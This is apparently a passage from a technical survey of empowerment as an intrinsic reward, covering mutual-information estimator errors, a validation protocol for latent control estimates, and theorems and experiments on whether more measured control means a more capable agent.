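McAllester and Stratos compared estimators on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian variables, whose mutual information can be calculated exactly. When the true value was 26.6 bits, InfoNCE with batches of 128 gave 7.0, MINE 13.5 and the Donsker-Varadhan bound 14.8. They had tuned every method using the true value, so these are best-case results. Their own method models $H(X)$ and $H(X\mid Y)$ separately and subtracts the second from the first. It gave 26.5 bits, but the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because the estimates of both terms can be too high. For an agent that knows $H(Z)$, only the second term needs a model, and the difference is a lower bound.

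Gaussian data are an easy case for such models. *InfoBridge* (2025) tested variables with 20 to 160 dimensions and true mutual information from 10 to 80, using 100,000 training samples. MINE and InfoNCE again missed the high values, while the paper's own method, which trains a generative model, came closest. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) finds that no estimator is best everywhere. Generative methods have an advantage when the dimension and the mutual information are high, but they need complex models even for simple relationships. Methods based on bounds work best with good compressed features, and the number of samples they need grows exponentially with the mutual information.

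Errors can be large even when the mutual information is low. *Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas* (2025) tested estimators on pairs of film reviews, represented by the internal features of language models. With features from Llama 3, one estimator gave 1.72 when the true value was about 2.1 and 1.23 when it was about 0.9. It ranked the two cases correctly but estimated the difference between them as 0.5 instead of about 1.2. The paper's own method was the most accurate on the Llama 3 features, but with features from BERT, an older model, MINE and InfoNCE were closer than the paper's method to the higher true value.

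Estimates can still be reliable when images have many pixels, however. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, found that the number of samples a neural estimator needs depends on how many underlying variables link the two sets of data, not on how many dimensions each set has. They obtained reliable estimates for 500-dimensional data from as few as 256 samples. A robot's camera image may similarly reflect only a few joint angles and positions.

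Abdelaleem and colleagues warn that compressing two variables separately can discard the information they share. An autoencoder trained on images without regard to the actions may do this. Even with unlimited data, all the estimators they tested gave values that were too low when each variable first passed through its own random non-linear network.

### Effects that are reliable but tiny

The remaining errors are specific to measuring control. Ji and colleagues warn that an agent can achieve high empowerment by changing variables that are controllable but meaningless. A better estimator makes this problem worse because it detects smaller effects.

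Noise added before the encoder separates tiny effects from large ones, as the action noise described earlier does. Suppose a robot has eight skills that lean its body to positions 1 cm apart and eight that walk it to places 1 m apart. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 5 cm to the positions leaves the walking skills at almost their full 3 bits but reduces the leaning skills from 3 bits to about 0.14. A plot of the estimate against the amount of noise shows at what scale the agent has control, while a single estimate does not. If the irrelevant variables are known in advance, one can also leave them out of the output, as Ji and colleagues do.

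### World models and their mistakes

The capacity calculation gives more weight to actions with distinctive results. If a learned world model predicts those results, an action also looks distinctive when the prediction is wrong.

For example, suppose 100 action sequences all have the same true effect, so the agent has no control. The outcome is a single number with noise of standard deviation 1, and the model's prediction for each sequence has a random error that is typically about as large. The highest and lowest predictions are then about 5 units apart, so choosing equally often between those two sequences appears to give over 0.9 bits of control. An agent that seeks empowerment compounds the problem by heading for the states where such errors are greatest.

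Checking the chosen actions with a second model, trained on different data, reduces the error but does not remove it. The second model's mistakes are independent of the first's, but they also make the two results look different, and any difference raises the mutual information, which is read as control. In the example, about 0.2 bits of error remain on average. A better check is to carry out the two sequences in the world and score a decoder on the results, because no decoder can score above zero on average when the true information is zero.

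Garg and colleagues can't do this while learning from recordings. Instead, they penalise departures from the recorded actions and train the model on those actions with the same noise they later add to the policy's actions. The model therefore learns from the kind of slightly altered action it will later evaluate, though this only helps close to the recorded behaviour.

### Action sequences missing from the data

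With five actions and ten steps, there are 9.8 million possible action sequences, and a million random recordings contain less than 10% of them. Ji and colleagues point out that Latent-GCE needs sufficient coverage of the action sequences in regions of high empowerment, which becomes harder to achieve as tasks gain dimensions. Random recordings seldom contain the sustained pushes that may take a robot furthest, and each extra motor makes them rarer. If eight motors each push forwards or backwards with equal chance, all eight push forwards in one step out of 256 on average, and in both of two successive steps once in 65,536 pairs.

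Action sequences missing from the data can bias an estimate in either direction. A model that extrapolates to them may predict effects that they don't have, while a method that stays close to the recorded actions omits real effects. The second error is easier to interpret, because an estimate based only on sequences that the data cover is a lower bound on what the agent can do, provided the model is accurate for those sequences. Estimates for two states are comparable only if the data cover similar actions in both.

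### An encoder that changes during training

A rise in estimated control may come from the agent learning, the encoder changing, or both. In the earlier one-feature example, with the latent noise fixed, making the feature ten times larger raised the value from 1.73 to 4.98 bits without any change in the agent. An encoder can also start to represent an object that the agent could already move, which looks the same on the curve as the agent learning to move it.

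A decoder that lags behind the encoder causes errors in the other direction. Suppose four skills move the features 3 units in the four compass directions, and a decoder scores 1.86 bits. If the encoder then rotates its latent space by a quarter turn, the old decoder gives the right skill a probability of 0.045 and scores −2.47 bits. The features contain as much information as before, and a retrained decoder would recover it.

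Zhao and colleagues refit the encoders and the channel matrix in every round before they compute the reward, which keeps the parts of the estimator consistent with one another. But the reward for the same state can differ between rounds, so an agent that reuses stored rewards learns from values on several scales. Storing the observations and recomputing the rewards avoids this.

To compare empowerment at different points in training, one can save the policy and encoder at each point and measure every policy with every encoder, training a new decoder for each pair. Comparing policies under the same encoder shows how behaviour differs, at least in the features that encoder keeps. If the estimate for a single policy varies with the encoder, that variation comes from the measurement.

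### A validation protocol

Song and Ermon proposed testing estimators on properties that mutual information must have, even where nobody knows its true value. On images, none of the estimators they considered passed all the tests. The same idea, together with checks against known answers, gives a protocol for latent control:

1. **Solve a small system exactly.** Compute the capacity of a small grid with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, turn its states into images, and run the whole method on them. In their work on language-model agents, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner compared their estimates with exact counts in two text games. Zhao and colleagues' analytical solution for the pendulum is a weaker check, because it shares their method's assumptions.

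2. **Remove all control.** In a simulator, replace each action with a random one before it reaches the world, but give the estimator the action the agent chose. The correct answer is zero, and anything clearly above it reveals overfitting or a copied action. McAllester and Stratos shuffled pairs of related news articles in this way, and their estimate fell from 120 bits to −2.4. For control, the teleporters with random exits in Garg and colleagues' maze come close.

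3. **Double the system.** Run two independent copies side by side and treat them as one. The value should double. In Song and Ermon's version with images, the contrastive and Donsker-Varadhan estimates hardly rose at all when the images shared a lot of information. An agent with 5 bits in each copy would fail with InfoNCE and 256 candidates, which can't report the correct 10.

4. **Rescale the encoder.** Multiply the features by 10, leave the assumed noise unchanged, and see whether the states keep their order. Garg and colleagues made a related check when they varied the action noise, but it concerned the average estimate and not the order of the states.

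5. **Use a held-out decoder.** Fix the encoder and the skills, train a new decoder on some of the trials, and score it on others that begin elsewhere. McAllester and Stratos scored their text models on separate test data. Abdelaleem and colleagues also repeat the estimate on smaller subsets of the data, extrapolate to correct the bias, and report a confidence interval. If the estimate keeps drifting as the subsets grow, there are too few data.

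6. **Compare several estimators.** Zhao and colleagues mapped two systems with five methods and repeated the training with ten random seeds. All five maps were right for a ball in a box, with high values in the middle. For the pendulum, only two resembled the analytical solution. Agreement in an easy system is therefore weak evidence about a harder one.

7. **Measure behaviour separately.** Ask the agent for particular results and count how often it produces them, without using the encoder or the decoder. Levy and colleagues tested whether their agents could reach goals, and Zhao and colleagues whether theirs could balance a pendulum. Ji and colleagues counted achievements in a game and the squares a ball had visited. In their ant task, this exposed a decoder that raised the empowerment estimate while the behaviour got worse.

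## Whether more measured control means a more capable agent

An estimate that passes these checks shows that an agent can reliably bring about many distinguishable outcomes. People who use empowerment as a reward usually also want the agent to do well at tasks nobody has specified yet.

Salge and colleagues introduce the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they decide this without going through the situations in which they might need it. Salge's group suggests that people value being prepared, and that empowerment measures preparedness. Their "AI empowerment hypothesis" is that an agent that seeks empowerment, with no task in mind, will behave in ways that help with a range of goals. One can spell out the argument in four premises:

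1. The agent does not yet know its task.
2. Any task it may get comes down to preferring some future states to others.
3. The more futures the agent can reliably choose between, the better the best of them is likely to be for that task.
4. Empowerment measures how many such futures there are.

Latent empowerment needs a fifth premise, that the features distinguish the outcomes that matter for the task.

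Salge and colleagues say the evidence for the hypothesis is not conclusive, with a clear exception when the state a designer wants has low empowerment, because an agent that seeks empowerment will not go there. For example, a robot that should dock at a charger in a corner would stay in the middle of the room. The hypothesis is therefore more plausible for an agent that is waiting for a task than for an agent that already has one.

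The fourth premise also depends on the horizon. On a grid of 100 cells, an agent with enough time can reach any cell from any other. Every cell then has the same empowerment, $\log_2 100 = 6.64$ bits, so empowerment gives no reason to prefer one cell to another.

### Empowered states are central

Early support for the hypothesis came from mazes. Cells with high empowerment tended to have a short average distance to all other cells, even though the agent looked only five steps ahead. Tom Anthony and colleagues found a similar correlation in 2008 in a world with a pushable box and in random networks. The correlation did not hold when the box was beyond the agent's horizon, and Salge's group knew of no general conditions under which it does.

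Ji and colleagues prove a theorem rather than report a correlation. They show that potential empowerment is a radius, whose centre $q$ is the distribution of future states that the agent produces when it draws its best skills at random. Each of those skills has the same divergence from $q$, equal to the empowerment. In the corner of the grid, for instance, $q$ gives each of the three reachable cells a probability of 1/3, so each outcome is $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits away from $q$.

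"Central" therefore refers to what the agent can bring about, and a central state need not be in the middle of a room. In one test, a key at the top of a hallway opened the closed parts of a small grid. The agent fetched the key before going to the middle.

Empowerment also measures the time an agent saves by committing to a skill. If the hiker at the peak picks one of the eight trails at random each time, reaching a particular village takes eight trips on average. Committing to the right trail takes one trip, and the peak's empowerment is $\log_2 8 - \log_2 1 = 3$ bits. Ji and colleagues prove this relation for discrete worlds. It explains why doors between rooms score highly, since the choice of skill there strongly affects which side the agent soon reaches.

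### A guaranteed benefit

Centrality supports the fourth premise. For the third, Ji and colleagues consider an agent that has learned its skills before it knows the reward. Once it learns the reward $r$, it picks the skill with the highest expected reward. Its average result over all possible rewards is

$$J(s)=\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\max_z\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(S_+)\mid s,z\big]\Big]$$

The theorem assumes finitely many states. Each state has its own reward, drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $1/b(s_+)$, where $b$ is a reference distribution such as the uniform one. (With this variance, splitting a state into two halves does not change the returns.) An agent with only one skill has $J=0$, so $J$ measures the benefit of having a choice. For any set of skills, with the information in nats,

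$$J(s)\ \ge\ \frac{I(Z;S_+\mid s)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}},\qquad c\approx0.8$$

This guarantees about 0.34 units of reward per bit. The proof has three steps:

1. The best skill does at least as well as the better of two options, which are any one skill $z$ and a skill drawn at random. Both have an average return of zero, so the better one earns half their average absolute difference.
2. That difference is Gaussian. Its standard deviation is the length of the vector $u_z$, which has one entry $\big(p(s_+\mid s,z)-p(s_+\mid s)\big)/\sqrt{b(s_+)}$ for each state. This gives $J\ge\|u_z\|/\sqrt{2\pi}$ for every skill.
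3. Skills whose outcomes differ little from the average carry little information. More precisely, the information is at most $c$ times the root mean square of $\|u_z\|$. Combining this with the second step gives the theorem.

The guarantee can be far below the true benefit. It is 0.34 for a choice between two certain outcomes, where $J$ is 0.80, and 1.03 for the hiker's eight villages, where $J$ is 4.03. Both examples count only the destinations as states. Ji and colleagues also found that the bound gets tighter as the agent's control over each outcome improves and looser as the number of outcomes grows.

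The result applies to learned features in two cases. If the encoder outputs a finite set of codes, as AC-State's does, the codes can be treated as states, and the theorem covers rewards that depend only on the code. If the world has finitely many states, latent empowerment is at most the empowerment over states, so even an encoder that loses information gives a valid, though lower, guarantee. In both cases, a skill decoder's average score on fresh experience is enough to obtain the guarantee.

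### A bound but not a ranking

Even with a lower bound on the benefit, the state with more empowerment may not be the better one. Ji and colleagues compare a state with two perfectly reliable skills to a state with three less reliable ones, each of which reaches its own target 77% of the time and otherwise lands on one of the other two targets. The table shows this comparison and a version in which the three skills succeed 80% of the time.

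| Starting state | Information | $J$, reward variance equal to number of targets | $J$, reward variance 1 everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two skills, always succeed | 1 bit | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Three skills, succeed 77% of the time | 0.57 bits | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Three skills, succeed 80% of the time | 0.66 bits | 1.03 | 0.59 |

The published comparison uses the first reward convention, which also gives the state with three targets larger rewards. With equal rewards, the reversal no longer occurs at 77%, but it does at 80%. A third option can therefore still be worth more than perfect reliability, even when it provides fewer bits.

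### Precision to no purpose

The guarantee does not hold in continuous spaces. Suppose a robot stands at a dial with 1,024 positions spread over one millimetre. It can set the dial to any position, and one latent feature records that position exactly, so the robot has 10 bits of control. From a doorway elsewhere, it can go to any of four rooms, each a 10-metre walk from the others, so it has 2 bits of control there.

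Suppose that, in every task, the reward changes by at most one point for each metre that something moves. An agent that seeks empowerment goes to the dial rather than the doorway, even though the dial's best and worst settings differ by at most 0.001 points in any task. Choosing the right room from the doorway can be worth 10 points on an errand.

Ji and colleagues prove the general version. For any number of skills $K$ and any distance $\epsilon$, there is a world in which each skill leads to its own target, all targets lie within $\epsilon$ of one point, and

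$$I(Z;S_+\mid s)=\gamma\log K,\qquad \text{difference in return between any two skills}\ \le\ 2\gamma\epsilon$$

for every reward that changes by at most one unit per unit of distance. As $K$ grows, the information has no upper limit, while the bound on the difference in return stays the same.

The theorem for finitely many states does not contradict this, because it gives each state an independent reward. If the dial belonged to a safe that opens at only one of the 1,024 positions, neighbouring positions would have very different rewards and the robot's precision would be useful. Whether precision is useful therefore depends on how the rewards vary, which empowerment does not measure.

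Adding noise before the encoder separated leaning from walking earlier. Enough noise would also make the dial give the agent less measured control than the rooms do. But choosing that noise level means deciding that millimetres don't matter, which is an assumption about future tasks.

Measuring distance in time steps, as METRA does, does not always solve the problem either. If the dial moves one position per step, its two ends are 1,023 steps apart, so METRA's encoder could place them further apart than two rooms 100 steps from each other.

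### Control over the wrong things

The theorem also assumes that rewards vary equally in every direction, so that no state or combination of states matters more than another. Ji and colleagues relax this assumption by giving the scaled rewards $\sqrt{b}\,r$ a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. This multiplies the guarantee by $\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}$, where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the variance in the direction where rewards vary least. If that variance is 0.01 instead of 1, the guarantee falls to a tenth of its value.

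$J$ can fall to zero however many bits the agent has, even if the total variance of the rewards stays fixed. Suppose every task the hiker might get concerns a town across the valley that none of the eight trails reaches. The peak still has 3 bits, but all eight skills earn the same, so $J$ is zero. $J$ is also zero if all eight villages always offer the same reward as each other.

For learned features, this is a strong reason to choose the output with some idea of the tasks. SEE's designers did this when they gave its decoder only the ball or the inventory.

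Ji and colleagues conclude that their work partly answers Salge's hypothesis. In worlds with finitely many states and evenly distributed rewards, empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt, but the hypothesis is not true in general. Their experiments are limited to small grids and other tabular worlds, so they don't show how often the counterexamples arise in practice. The tasks people give robots mostly concern objects, places and people, and an agent with more control over those may well be more useful.

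### Control and reaching goals

Instead of assuming a distribution of rewards, one can list the goals and ask how often the agent reaches each. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* connects this approach to empowerment. It considers a person who acts in a world that also contains a robot, and asks how much power the person has there. The person pursues a goal $G$, one of $N$ equally likely candidates, and the sequence of states that follows is the trajectory $\xi$. The paper compares three quantities:

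- **Capability** $C_g$ is the probability that the person reaches goal $g$ when pursuing it. (The paper also allows a discount for goals reached late.)
- **Goal revelation** is $I(G;\xi\mid s)$, which is how much an observer learns from the trajectory about the goal the person pursued.
- **Empowerment** $\mathfrak{E}(s)$ is the closed-loop capacity from the person's actions to the whole trajectory, with directed information as the measure.

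The main theorem puts them in order:

$$B(s)\ \le\ I(G;\xi\mid s)\ \le\ I(A\to\xi\mid s)\ \le\ \mathfrak{E}(s)$$

The third term is the directed information from the actions the person actually takes. The floor $B$ depends on the capabilities. If no trajectory reaches two goals and the average capability is $\bar C\ge 1/N$, the simplest version is

$$B=\log_2N-h(\bar C)-(1-\bar C)\log_2(N-1)$$

where $h(\bar C)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $\bar C$. An observer can guess that the person was pursuing whichever goal they reached, and this guess is right with a probability of at least $\bar C$. Fano's inequality, which relates the frequency of wrong guesses to the remaining uncertainty, then gives the floor. With two goals and a capability of 0.9 for each, it is 0.53 bits.

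Being able to reach goals therefore implies empowerment. The converse is false, as the paper shows with a board of seven switches and four goals. Under one robot policy, the person can flip one switch or none at each of three steps, but the robot blocks every goal. This gives $8^3=512$ possible trajectories, or 9 bits of empowerment. Under the other policy, the switches are frozen and the person can reach any of the four goals at any step, which gives only 13 trajectories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment would choose the first policy and leave every goal out of reach. The dial example has the same problem, but this world is small, discrete and noiseless, so measuring the capacity exactly does not help.

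Goal revelation does not imply capability either. Suppose an interface delivers the intended one of two outcomes 90% of the time and otherwise fails visibly, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the two outcomes, an observer can infer the goal just as well, but the person never gets what they want. Such a swap is harmless for an agent's own skills, because the labels have no prior meaning and the agent can learn which skill leads where. The swap does matter when someone uses goal revelation to judge whether a person can operate a robot.

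Empowerment and goal revelation agree better in less contrived worlds. The researchers generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, eight actions and five outcomes, and treated every outcome as a candidate goal. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits and goal revelation 0.497. The same state ranked highest on both measures in 57.8% of the environments. Two unrelated rankings of 50 states would share a top state only 2% of the time, so the agreement is much stronger than the paper's comparison to a coin flip suggests. The state with the highest goal revelation was on average at the 98th percentile for empowerment. However, because every outcome was a goal, the agent had no useless control to acquire, which made agreement more likely.

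A second floor allows goals to overlap and needs only two averages from recorded behaviour. Let $P$ be the fraction of attempts that reach the goal pursued, and $q$ the average number of goals a trajectory satisfies, intended or not, divided by $N$. Then

$$I(G;\xi\mid s)\ \ge\ P\log_2\frac{P}{q}+(1-P)\log_2\frac{1-P}{1-q}$$

Suppose one asks a robot for one of eight results at random. It succeeds 75% of the time, and each trajectory satisfies one goal on average, so $q=1/8$. The robot's control is then at least 1.49 bits, apart from sampling error, and no encoder was necessary to establish this. (The floor is also positive when $P$ is below $q$, since reliably missing a goal also reveals it.)

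This provides a check on a learned latent space. If the sequence of features shows which goals the robot has reached, the same floor applies to closed-loop empowerment over that sequence, so an estimate of 0.5 bits would mean that the estimator or its set of skills had missed control the robot has. If the features don't show which goals it has reached, the encoder may be responsible for the low estimate. A high estimate, however, does not show that the robot can reach any of the eight results. The theorems also assume that the person, the robot and the observer all see the full state.

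### Empowerment over representations

So far, the encoder has been fixed while the agent's control varied. Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, apply empowerment to the choice of representation itself. The channel's input is a sequence $U$ of $T$ edits, such as adding or removing a concept, and its output is the representation $M_T$ that results. Representational empowerment is

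$$\mathcal{R}_T(m)=\max_{p(u)}I(U;M_T\mid m)$$

where $m$ is the present representation. On its own, this has the same weakness as control over a dial. If $n$ edits lead to $n$ different representations that all support the same behaviour, the value is $\log n$ although nothing useful has changed. An agent that could rename its latent features in many ways would score highly.

Dai and colleagues therefore define a grounded version, which replaces $M_T$ with a list of the goals the agent achieves when it plans with $M_T$ and carries out the plan. Under this version, the $n$ edits are worth zero. The grounded value can never exceed the original, by the same data-processing inequality that limits latent empowerment.

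For larger problems, the researchers use a simpler score, the number of goals achieved minus $\lambda$ times the cost of the representation. If $\lambda$ is positive but small enough, the highest-scoring representation lets the agent achieve as many goals as possible at the lowest cost, and contains only what is relevant to at least one of them. As the researchers note, this score no longer estimates channel capacity. Results based on it support choosing representations by the goals they make achievable, but only indirectly support measuring empowerment in bits.

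The experiments with a fixed set of representations are closer to the definition. In one, 70 people worked out how flasks in an alchemy game affect one another, and chose at each step whether to see the results at coarse, medium or fine resolution. Medium was the most common choice, at 43%, and people who used it more achieved slightly more goals (a correlation of 0.24). Representational empowerment predicted the choice of resolution better than the alternatives, while ordinary empowerment best predicted which flask people would manipulate.

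Simulated agents then learned similar causal rules under different criteria. Agents that used representational empowerment to choose the resolution and ordinary empowerment to choose their actions recovered the rules in new tasks with an F1 score of 0.70. Choosing the resolution at random reduced this to 0.38. Agents that used ordinary empowerment for both choices scored 0.12, below the 0.37 of agents that chose everything at random. Ordinary empowerment favoured the finest resolution, even when that resolution was too noisy, because more levels meant more distinguishable states. This is the clearest experimental case here of an agent doing worse because it sought more measured control.

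Representational empowerment's selections were also questionable. It selected the fine resolution 91% of the time even when the coarse one was the most reliable. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the 1,000 observations per task, which were enough to average out the noise. With only 20, it selected the coarse resolution 59% of the time.

In two grid games, a language model proposed new concepts and actions, and the system used the simpler score to choose which to keep. Over three runs per game, the system solved 47% and 48% of held-out tasks with the resulting libraries, compared with 3% and 6% when it kept every proposal that worked reliably. One held-out environment required placing two pairs of objects next to each other, and every method failed there at least 85% of the time. None of the goals used for scoring involved a relation between objects, so a concept such as "next to" could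 not score well enough to be kept. This is another instance of the problem of uneven rewards, because the score depends on which goals are used.

None of this work used learned neural features. A concept can be added to or removed from a library on its own, whereas changing an encoder's weights usually affects many features at once. The nearest equivalent is to choose which features of a trained encoder to keep by testing which goals the agent can still achieve. Thirty-two features have over four billion subsets, too many to test, so one would have to score the features one at a time, as Dai and colleagues score proposed concepts. They warn that such scores count redundant elements twice and undervalue elements that work only together, like the two features of the shaking camera.
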